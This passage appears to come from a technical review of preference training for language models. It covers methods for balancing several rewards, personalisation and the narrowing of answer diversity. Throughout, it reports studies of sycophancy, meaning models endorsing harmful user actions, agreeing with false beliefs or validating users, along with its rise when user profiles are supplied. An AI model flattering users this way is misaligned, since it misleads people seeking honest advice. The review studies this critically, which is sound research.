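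On general advice, Qwen3-8B's explicit endorsement rate fell from 82.6% to 48.6% after training, close to the human rate of 49.6%. But about two thirds of the trained model's replies still endorsed the user's action implicitly, compared with about half of the human replies, and the main measure doesn't count implicit endorsements.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried rewarding neutrality by training a version of Qwen3-8B to prefer replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the user. This model gave neutral replies to 96% of the harmful statements, but it accepted the user's framing and validated the user's emotions significantly more often than the PlurPO model did. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, it replied that the user's feelings were valid and said nothing about the cheating, which a user could easily take as approval.

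Two experiments show that the simulated people contribute to PlurPO's effect. Telling Qwen3-8B to consider everyone affected lowered its endorsement of harmful statements from 52.3% to 12.7%, while PlurPO lowered it to 2.8%. When the model chose between replies by its own preference, with everything else about PlurPO unchanged, endorsement rose to 59.2%. In the first cycle on general advice, the simulated people vetoed criticism about as often as praise, with at least one of them vetoing 84% of explicit criticisms and 85% of explicit endorsements.

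However, no experiment compares the veto with averaging the same people's judgements or taking a majority vote. The results support asking the affected people, but they don't show that a veto is the best way to combine the answers. A veto also discards information, because a reply that one person rejects counts the same as one that all four reject. With Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated people at first vetoed every reply, which left no training signal. An average could still have ranked those replies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to adapt the procedure for each of the other models, and one option was to remove the user's veto.

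The method has other drawbacks. Some trained models answered as if they were characters in the user's story and described their own hurt feelings. On the harmful statements, this happened in 26.7% of Qwen3-8B's replies, and an extra round of training reduced it to 4.9%. The simulated people also know only the user's account of events and may reflect the model's stereotypes. Many sycophantic replies, such as praise for a weak poem or agreement with a false belief about history, affect only the user, so there would be no one else to veto them.

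### Over-correction

PlurPO also made Qwen3-8B more likely to blame posters in the Reddit conflicts who had done nothing wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the trained model still had the best overall balance of the two kinds of error. Whether users would accept that balance depends on which error harms them more. A person told to apologise to someone who mistreated them may be worse off than one who receives undeserved support.

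Nothing in the method stops the model from becoming too critical. On general advice, Qwen3-8B's endorsement rate was 83% after one cycle, 70% after two and 45% after three. When training ended, the rate was already below the human rate and still falling. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the model was over-optimising the simulated people's approval, which only approximates good advice.

The final endorsement rate also depends on α, which controls how strongly training raises the probability of preferred replies. In preliminary runs on general advice, the rate ranged from 80% with α = 0 to 33% with α = 0.8. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose α = 0.5 because it came close to the human rate while keeping role confusion low. Although PlurPO needs no human answers during training, they used human answers to decide how far training should go, much as they might have used them to choose a weight.

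Developers have also overcorrected for other biases. Older reward models often favoured long answers, so developers curated the training data to remove this preference. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise length, so they sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a correct but wordy one.

Developers can't detect over-correction with tests in which the user is always wrong. A model that criticised every user would score perfectly on the harmful statements and on the Reddit posts where the forum blamed the poster. The conflicts told from both sides can reveal over-correction, because a model that always blames the narrator would blame both people for the same dispute. On that test, the trained Qwen3-8B blamed both narrators about as often as it cleared both.

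## Keeping several rewards or models apart until use

Each penalty, limit and weight described so far fixes the balance between signals before anyone uses the model. Developers can postpone that choice. They can train on each signal separately, or train one model that accepts different preferences, and settle the balance when someone asks a question. There are four main ways to do this:

| Approach | What developers train | What they store | How the weights enter | Cost of an answer |
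|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging parameters | One model per reward | Each model, or just its changes from the starting model | As proportions in the average | Same as for one model |
| Preferences in the prompt | One model, on many combinations of preferences | One model | As text before the question | Slightly longer prompt |
| Combining during generation | One model per reward, or only the reward models | All of them | In the mix of predictions, or in the ranking of candidate answers | Several models running at once, or several candidates |
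| Inferring preferences | A reward model that takes a description of the user as an input | The reward model and a few numbers per user | Through the user's past choices | A few questions to each new user, plus a policy that can use the description |

### Averaging the parameters of separate models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed fine-tuning one copy of a model on each reward and then averaging the copies' parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. With two rewards, the result is

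θ = (1 − λ) · θ₁ + λ · θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two copies, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that anyone can set after training. Two training runs cover every value of λ. Training on a weighted sum of the rewards takes a new run for every set of weights.

The average of two networks needn't be a working network, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. Averaging works here because both copies start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it. Within a small region, each reward looks roughly like a rounded hill with its peak at the copy trained on it:

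R₁(θ) ≈ R₁(θ₁) − η₁ · ‖θ − θ₁‖²  and  R₂(θ) ≈ R₂(θ₂) − η₂ · ‖θ − θ₂‖²

Here η₁ and η₂ measure how steeply the rewards fall away. The weighted reward (1 − μ) · R₁ + μ · R₂ is highest where the two slopes cancel, which is at

θ = ( (1 − μ) · η₁ · θ₁ + μ · η₂ · θ₂ ) / ( (1 − μ) · η₁ + μ · η₂ )

This is an average of θ₁ and θ₂, so some value of λ gives exactly the model that training on the weighted reward would have produced. But λ equals μ only if the hills are equally steep. If the second is four times as steep as the first, λ = 0.5 corresponds to a weight of only 0.2 on the second reward. A slider set halfway may therefore weight the two rewards unequally. Similarly, when developers add up scores, the stated weights can differ from the effective ones.

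The argument weakens if the rewards are sensitive to different parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, with R₁ peaking at (0, 0) and R₂ at (1, 1). R₁ falls nine times as fast along the first parameter as along the second, and R₂ does the reverse. With equal weights on the two rewards, the best model is at (0.1, 0.9), where each reward is 0.9 below its peak. No average of the two copies reaches that point. The best average, at (0.5, 0.5), leaves each reward 2.5 below its peak.

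In one of their main experiments, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise news articles, using one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They measured how far the curve of results from averaging fell short of an ideal point, and did the same for the curve from training on various weighted rewards. Averaging scored 0.367 and training on weighted rewards scored 0.340, where lower is better. On summaries of Reddit posts, averaging was slightly ahead, with 1.176 against 1.186. Two training runs therefore gave nearly the same range of trade-offs as a much larger number of runs.

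In image captioning, averaging did worse than weighted training when one reward was a metric that conflicted strongly with the others. Rame and colleagues say that fully opposed rewards are likely to give poorer results, because the copies move further apart during training. Accuracy and user approval may be opposed in this way on prompts where the user is wrong, but Rame and colleagues didn't test that case.

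### One model told what the user wants

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, compared averaging with a single model given the user's preferences in its prompt. They used three pairs of opposed preferences: answers written for a primary school pupil or a PhD student, concise or with full background, and friendly or unfriendly. They trained Tulu-7B and used GPT-4 to simulate the raters.

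For the averaging method, they trained one policy for each of the six preferences and averaged the three policies for the preferences a user wanted. For the single model, they added three preferences to each training prompt and used the average of the scores for those preferences as the reward. They trained this model on all eight combinations.

The descriptions switch each preference on or off. A model could also learn to follow numerical weights, such as 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for warmth, if each training prompt stated a different set of weights and the reward were calculated with that set. Jang and colleagues saw no straightforward way to feed such numbers to a language model, so their results offer little evidence of how finely a user could adjust the balance.

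Jang and colleagues tested six methods against each other on 50 prompts, with every combination of preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, the averaged models won 55.2% of their comparisons and the prompted model won 52.5%. Human judges reversed the order, with win rates of 58.7% for the prompted model and 55.3% for the averaged models. In direct comparisons between the two, people preferred the prompted model 56.2% of the time. The human judgments are probably more reliable, since GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels. The researchers chose which version of each policy to keep by its reward on the same 50 prompts, so the results may overstate how well the trained models do on new prompts.

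Describing the preferences to the original model, with no further training, worked less well. It won 44.7% of its comparisons in the human evaluation.

Averaging is easier to extend to new preferences. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, they trained two new policies for averaging, but retrained the prompted model on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 then preferred the averaged models in 59.1% of direct comparisons. With ten pairs of opposed preferences, 20 policies would cover 1,024 combinations. A prompted model might not need training on every combination, however, because it could learn from a sample how to handle the rest.

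Both methods gave something up. When GPT-4 judged only which answer was more helpful in general, a model trained with ordinary RLHF did best.

### Combining models or scores during generation

Developers can also run several models side by side and combine their predictions. The exact solution for the trained policy, given at the start, shows why this can work. If two policies come from the same starting model and the same β, one trained on r₁ and the other on r₂, then the policy for (1 − w) · r₁ + w · r₂ is

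π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^(1 − w) · π₂(y | x)^w

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

In the earlier example with an accuracy signal and an approval signal, a policy trained only on accuracy with β = 2 agrees with the false belief 5% of the time, and one trained only on approval agrees 90% of the time. Combining the two policies gives 14% with w = 0.2 and 54% with w = 0.6. Training on the weighted rewards gives the same rates.

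The formula applies to whole answers, but language models write one token at a time, so mixing and rescaling the models' predictions at each token only approximates it. The models also need to divide text into the same tokens, and all of them have to run for every answer.

In their captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found that combining the copies' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, but doubled the computation needed to produce a caption. They argue that parameter averaging works because it approximates combining predictions as long as the copies' parameters stay close together.

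Best-of-N selection needs only one language model. Separate reward models score its candidate answers, and the user's weights determine which one is selected, so changing the weights requires no retraining. But the method can only choose among the answers the model writes, and the computation needed rises with the number of candidates.

### Reward models that infer a user's preferences

Few users could say how much weight they put on warmth, so *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers each user's preferences from a handful of choices. A small network, called an encoder, converts several of one person's comparisons into a short list of numbers, z, that describes the person. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so the same answer can score differently for different people.

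Developers train both parts together to maximise

E[ log σ( r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z) ) ] − KL( q(z | the person's choices) ‖ p(z) )

where y₁ is the answer the person chose, y₂ is the one they rejected, and q is the encoder's distribution over z. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry fit, with z added. The second keeps each description close to a common starting distribution p(z), so that a few clicks don't produce an extreme profile. The only extra data developers need is a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

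Comparisons don't determine the scale of each person's rewards, which causes trouble when one policy has to learn from everyone's rewards. Poddar and colleagues replace an answer's raw score with the average probability that the person would prefer it to the other answers in the data. This is the Borda count for a single person, and it puts everyone's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their main language experiment used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers on several attributes. Of two simulated users, one always preferred the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. With Llama-2-7B, the new reward model predicted the users' choices 76.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 49.5% for the distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues.

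The test favoured the new method because Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which both users agreed. A single reward can hardly beat 50% on the remaining pairs. The result shows that the encoder could tell two very different users apart, but the gain would be smaller with real people, who agree about many answers. With four simulated users and the much smaller GPT-2, the new method's accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for the ordinary model.

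The method still beat the alternatives when a quarter of a user's answers were flipped at random, but with half flipped it did no better than an ordinary reward model. Each user answered between two and eight questions from a fixed set, which is more orderly than the feedback people give in conversation. Poddar and colleagues trained policies only on simulated robot tasks, where choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed. In their language experiments, they trained only reward models.

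Park and colleagues give a theoretical account of a similar idea. All users share a set of learned features ψ(x, y), and user i's reward is a weighted sum of them:

rᵢ(x, y) = θᵢ · ψ(x, y)

Developers learn the features from all users' data, so they need a new user's comparisons only to estimate the weights θᵢ. If there are too few comparisons even for that, developers can group similar users and learn one set of weights per group. This makes the estimates less noisy, but the shared reward may not fit any one member well.

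Personal rewards can reflect minority preferences that a pooled reward neglects and still make a model more sycophantic. In the earlier 70/30 example, training on the pooled reward with β = 5 raised agreement with a false belief only from 20% to 26%. If each group had its own reward, the majority, who mildly preferred agreement, would receive the agreeing reply 97% of the time and the minority almost never. Overall agreement would then be 68%, because the minority's opposing preference would no longer weaken the majority's influence on the reward.

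### What happens when a model knows its user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of personal information on 14 models, among them GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. They used the SycoDrift messages, each written to draw agreement from one synthetic user, and changed only the text placed before the message. A profile was a single paragraph about a user. Some conditions also included a conversation of about 32,000 tokens, either personal or made up of unrelated questions on maths, science and coding. The table shows how much the average rate of inappropriate agreement changed:

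| Text placed before the message | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then that user's conversation | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| Technical conversation without a profile | −1.45 |

The matching profile raised the rate in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Its average effect was almost the same on high-stakes and medium-stakes claims. The technical conversation lowered the rate slightly, so extra text doesn't explain the increase. A personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different user, which shows that an exact match isn't essential.

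The users were synthetic and their messages were meant to tempt the models, so these figures don't estimate how often a deployed assistant would fail. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from real people. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges sent their everyday questions to a chatbot, an average of 90 each. Jain and colleagues then gave five models either a student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them, and asked for advice on ten conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which forum users had blamed the poster. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

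Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time, and a memory profile raised that rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's rate didn't change significantly with a profile but rose by 25 points with the full conversations. GPT 5.1's rate didn't change significantly with either.

The prompt that contained the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, which may explain some of the increase. Synthetic conversations with no details about the student raised sycophancy too in three of the models, by 5 to 15 points, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a small decrease with technical conversation. The two studies used different models, filler text and definitions of sycophancy, any of which could explain the difference.

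Jain and colleagues also asked two models to explain political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving the models the conversation history made no significant difference by itself. The explanations matched the students' views more closely only when the model could accurately infer the student's politics.

Both studies personalise the prompt without changing the reward. The models were already trained when they were given a profile, so the results show how existing models use personal information. A policy trained on inferred personal rewards might behave differently. Rame, Jang, Poddar and their colleagues didn't measure sycophancy. A direct test would train one policy on a pooled reward and another on personal rewards inferred from the same comparisons, then test both on the SycoDrift messages. Of the methods above, the model that takes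 preferences in its prompt is closest to what these studies tested, because an instruction to be friendly could act like a profile of someone who enjoys agreement.

### Who should set the weights

If users set the weights, they can choose flattery, perhaps without knowing it, because they may see only a label such as "supportive" and not realize that accuracy has fallen.

Someone has to choose the weights, and there is a case for letting users do it. Rame and colleagues argue that developers who fix the weights before training make an uncertain decision on behalf of people whose needs they don't know. They cite Kirk and colleagues' phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" for models that reflect a small number of mostly American raters. A visible setting would let people dispute the trade-off and change it as their needs change. Someone rehearsing a job interview may want blunt criticism in the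 afternoon and encouragement that evening. Jang and colleagues add that users who declare their preferences can decide how much about themselves to reveal.

This argument is weaker when a model infers the weights, because the user hasn't made a deliberate choice, as they would by moving a slider towards warmth. Someone who clicks on agreeable replies may never have wanted to be misled, and might choose accuracy if asked. The encoder's only input is the clicks, so it would encode a momentary liking for agreement as a lasting preference.

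The case for limits is that a user's consent doesn't make every harm acceptable. Rame and colleagues repeat Kirk and colleagues' warning that personalisation can reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see, and add that it may worsen political polarisation. Advice also affects people who have no control over the setting, such as the partner or colleague in the user's story. PlurPO gave simulated versions of those people a veto, which would do little to protect them if the user could turn it off.

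Rame and colleagues favour personalisation within bounds, and suggest that developers could set those bounds by choosing which models to average. If developers inspect each model and leave out any trained purely on approval, no setting of λ can select such a model. This helps, but the average of two acceptable models may not be acceptable, so developers would also have to test the settings in between.

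Capping the weight on approval isn't enough to prevent sycophancy, because even a small weight can favour agreement when a user asks for advice and there is no fact to check. A limit on measured sycophancy is safer if it holds at every setting a user can choose. An average over users could hide high sycophancy among those who chose the most flattering setting.

The most defensible division seems to be for users to control length, technical level and manner, while developers set a minimum standard for correcting false and harmful claims. Most of the preferences Jang and colleagues studied are ones users would control. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth can reduce accuracy, so developers would need to check that the model meets the minimum standard with the friendliest manner switched on. Personal advice has no reference answers, so developers would also have to decide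 what counts as a failure there before they could enforce any standard.

The same question applies to memory on a smaller scale. Jain and colleagues suggest that assistants show which remembered details shaped an answer and let users turn personalisation down. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for factual correction. Leaving it out would take the decision away from the user when a preference for agreement is most harmful, but the assistant would first have to recognise that the user was wrong.

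## Narrower answers and narrower viewpoints

A model trained on a single reward can give answers that are too similar, which is one reason to train separate models for different groups. This narrowing takes three forms, and a model can show one without the others.

Answers to the same prompt may become less varied. A model asked fifty times for a metaphor about time might compare it to a river in forty of its replies. Researchers sample many answers to one prompt and count distinct word sequences, compare the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), or have an AI judge label the main idea in each. The labels give an effective number of ideas:

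exp( −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the share of answers with idea i. A result of 3 means that the answers are as varied as if three ideas were equally common.

One group's viewpoint may displace the others in a model's answers. A model could defend individual freedom in a hundred different wordings and never argue for duty to one's family. Researchers check for this by comparing a model's positions with people's survey answers, or by counting how often it takes each side when the question favours neither.

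A model may also behave well only on the criteria its reward scored. To detect this, researchers must keep some criteria out of training, as in the medical experiment where rubric coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half.

### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Suppose a prompt has two reasonable answers, the starting model gives each of them half the time, and 60% of raters prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the first answer a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(β × 0.41), which equals 1.5 to the power β:

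| β | First answer | Second answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1.96 |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 1.43 |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 1.09 |

The reward is the same in every row and matches the raters' 60% split, so the near-unanimity comes from the optimisation pressure. More clicks would only make the 0.41 estimate more precise.

β = 1 isn't a neutral setting either. It reproduces the raters' split here only because the starting model gave both answers equally often. If that model had already given the first answer 80% of the time, training with β = 1 would raise this to 86%.

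*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) shows that a whole viewpoint also disappears as β grows if every answer on that side earns even slightly less reward than every answer on the other side.

### Variety before and after preference tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early, careful test of whether RLHF narrows a model's answers, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version. They measured how much the summaries varied in wording and meaning, and how often sentences from different summaries contradicted each other.

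Kirk and colleagues found that the RLHF version's summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and meaning, but there was no meaningful difference in contradictions between them. Across different posts, its summaries were only slightly less varied. Best-of-16 selection with a reward model didn't reduce variety across posts in wording or meaning, so using a reward model can't be the whole explanation.

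Some results fit the simple theory less well. A stronger KL penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied starting model, but in this experiment it reduced variety further. Real training apparently loses variety in ways the exact solution leaves out. Kirk and colleagues also saw no meaningful differences in early tests on general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

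The RLHF model also generalized much better than the supervised one to multi-step instructions unlike those in training, as judged by GPT-4. A model can therefore give less varied answers to each prompt while handling a wider range of prompts well. This result doesn't test the third kind of narrowing, because the answers were still judged by general preference.

Later work mostly agrees that preference tuning reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a comparison by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. For between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the answers sampled after alignment all had essentially the same meaning.

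*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a more extreme case. On prompts where every option should have been equally likely, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts the gap between options exceeded 14 in log-odds, or more than a million to one. Raising the temperature, which evens out a model's probabilities, can't overcome a gap that large. The paper traces the problem to post-training aimed at following instructions, which includes more than preference tuning.

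According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's answers either less varied or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Sameness across models

If different models gave different answers, users could recover some variety by switching between them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers differ in *Artificial Hivemind*, using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. They sampled 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models and measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

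In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarities need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was still about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.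 In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Pairs this similar are therefore two to three times as common as the new baseline predicts, a much smaller effect than in the original comparison. In a revised text, Jiang and colleagues describe their baseline as only a reference for the scale.

The critics don't dispute that answers are concentrated. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% used a river. Among replies that used a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

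Neither study shows how varied people's answers would be. Human writers might also often compare time to a river, since the comparison is ancient. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid writers but discarded it because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions. Both studies tested finished models, so they can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of shared training data.

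### Raters who prefer the familiar

Variety can also fall when all groups agree. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the loss to typicality bias, raters' tendency to favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that raters tend to prefer answers to which the base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward that fitted their preferences perfectly would therefore still contain the bias.

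To see the effect, suppose that raters' scores are the quality of an answer plus a bonus of α × log π_base(y|x). The exact solution then becomes

π_β(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + αβ) · exp( β · quality )

Suppose a starting model gives three equally good answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 5, the trained model gives them 83%, 14% and 3% of the time. Training favours the most predictable answer, although it is no better than the other two.

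### Candidates that are too alike

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that those answers ideally come from the current family of models, because such data make training more reliable. If the current model expresses a minority viewpoint in 5% of its answers, only 9.5% of random pairs contain both viewpoints. The other comparisons can't show which viewpoint a rater prefers. Each round of training can then shrink the minority viewpoint's share further and leave the next raters with even less choice.

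Before building the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) surveyed 15,000 people, with representative samples from five countries, and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 leading models. The people's preferences varied substantially more than the models' answers. The researchers also found that the usual ways of collecting comparisons couldn't capture how people differ, even on two of the most important dimensions of global values, because the candidate answers were too similar.

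Community Alignment gives each rater four candidates instead of two. This alone helps a little, since 19% of random sets of four would contain both sides if 5% of answers expressed a minority viewpoint. The larger change is that a single prompt generates all the candidates, so they can differ by design. Papernotes' *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a summary of the paper, calls the proposed method negative correlation sampling. The drawback is that some candidates may be answers the model would rarely write itself, whereas Lambert recommends training on answers that resemble the model's own.

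### Losing the other side of an argument

A narrow default matters less if users can ask for something else. Dierking and colleagues tested whether users still can after one-sided training. They used CDEval, a set of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, each matching one end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They used supervised fine-tuning to train copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of six dimensions, and also tried direct preference optimisation on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

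Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which were absent from training. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the opposite side. For example, a model trained towards individualism would choose the individualist option even when told to answer as a collectivist. In RLHF and direct preference optimisation, a larger β made the models even less able to follow such instructions. The models could still argue for the other side in their own words for longer, but that ability eventually declined too.

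Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Most occurred because the models could no longer tell which option matched the other viewpoint. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3.1 to match options to viewpoints, its success at following instructions to take either side rose from near zero to over 90%, and it largely kept its trained default. Developers may therefore be able to restore this ability with little change to what the model says when nobody specifies a side.

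The training labels were more one-sided than most real preference data, because they normally favoured one side on every question. The experiment shows what strong one-sided pressure can do, but a 60% majority might have less effect. In practice, the favoured side may often be Western. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, say that models used worldwide disproportionately reflect Western values, and offer a preference dataset based on the Integrated Values Survey as a partial remedy.

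### When less variety is the aim

Developers want some loss of variety. Dierking and colleagues describe narrowing as the intended effect of post-training, which should make good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare. If a model answers a factual question correctly 60% of the time and makes four different mistakes 10% of the time each, its effective number of answers is 3.4. Training that raises the correct answer to 96% and cuts each mistake to 1% lowers that number to 1.25 without losing any useful variety.

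The TruthfulQA result is hard to interpret because the share of questions with one cluster of answers doesn't measure whether those answers are correct. A model should give the same correct answer every time to a question about a common misconception. Some of the fall in variety after RLHF could also be due to training removing bad summaries.

This defence is weaker for metaphors, dilemmas and random choices, where the missing answers weren't mistakes. It also doesn't apply to typicality bias, which removes answers as good as the ones that remain. A fair measure would count only acceptable answers and compare their variety with a human sample's or another stated target. Someone would have to decide what is acceptable, and for contested moral questions that decision could exclude a viewpoint.

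### Ways of restoring variety

The simplest remedies change only the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* has the model write out a probability distribution over answers, instead of calling it repeatedly and getting the most common answer each time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a judge could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and more answers became unclassifiable. The researchers didn't test the quality of the answers.

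Developers can also reward variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a bonus for novelty to increase variety while keeping alignment comparable to ordinary RLHF. It also describes earlier work that replaced the KL penalty with other distance measures, which increased variety but reduced alignment.

A variety bonus is one more weighted signal, and it rewards variety whether the answers are useful or nonsensical. Suppose the bonus equals the policy's entropy, −Σ π log π, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. With a weight of 1 and no KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), so the two answers in the 60% example stay at 60% and 40%. But if there are also 1,000 nonsensical answers, each scoring five points below the second answer, they receive 73% of the probability in total.

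Dierking and colleagues instead let developers state how often each viewpoint should appear. They call this distribution the target, q, and penalise the policy for departing from it. If p_RLHF is the distribution of viewpoints after ordinary training, the new policy's distribution is

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1 − α) · q(s)^α,  where α = β / (β + η)

for each viewpoint s. A smaller η means a stronger penalty. Within each viewpoint, the policy still favours the same answers as before. With a 60/40 target and η = 1, the first answer in the earlier example rises to 68% at β = 10 instead of 98%, and it never exceeds 69% however large β becomes.

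One AI judge identifies the prompts that raise the chosen issue, and another rates where each answer stands on it. Training then pools the ratings from all those prompts and compares them with the target. In preliminary tests in two settings, the method pushed a Llama 3 model towards the rewarded side of one dimension and brought its answers on another closer to the target. Because the ratings are pooled, a model could meet the target by always taking one side on some topics and the other side on the rest.

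Like the voting rules discussed earlier, matching the raters' distribution does not depend on whether a belief is true, so developers would first have to decide which questions should get a mix of answers.

### Whether narrowing and sycophancy go together

Strong optimisation can increase both narrowing and sycophancy, because it magnifies a slight preference for agreement with the user just as it magnifies a small majority view.

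Narrower answers and narrower viewpoints can look very different in a test, because a sycophantic model changes its answer with the user. Suppose 60% of users hold one view on a contested question, 40% hold the opposite view, and the model sides with each user 98% of the time. Each user gets almost the same answer every time. Pooled across users, however, the model supports the first view 59.6% of the time, so it appears to reflect the population almost perfectly. A model that gave everyone the first view 98% of the time would look much narrower, even though it wouldn't be adapting its answers to users.

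Reducing sycophancy may therefore make answers more uniform across users. This is good when a user's belief is false, but less clearly good when users disagree about values. The loss that Dierking and colleagues found might also make a model resist users on one side and agree too readily with those on the other. This is a guess, because they tested explicit instructions to take a side, not users who mentioned their own opinions.

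None of the studies described here measures both narrowing and sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that more varied candidate answers could help capture raters' preferences against unwarranted validation. Community Alignment offers some support, since its raters barely favoured agreement, but the two answers in most of its comparisons were equally agreeable. Candidate answers can express different values without differing in whether they challenge the user.

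To separate the two effects, researchers could ask a model each question in three versions: one neutral, one from a user who holds a view, and one from a user who holds the opposite view. They would then sample many answers to each version. A narrowed model would give much the same answers to all three. A sycophantic model would give each user uniform answers, but those answers would differ between the two users, and its answers to the neutral version might not have narrowed at all.
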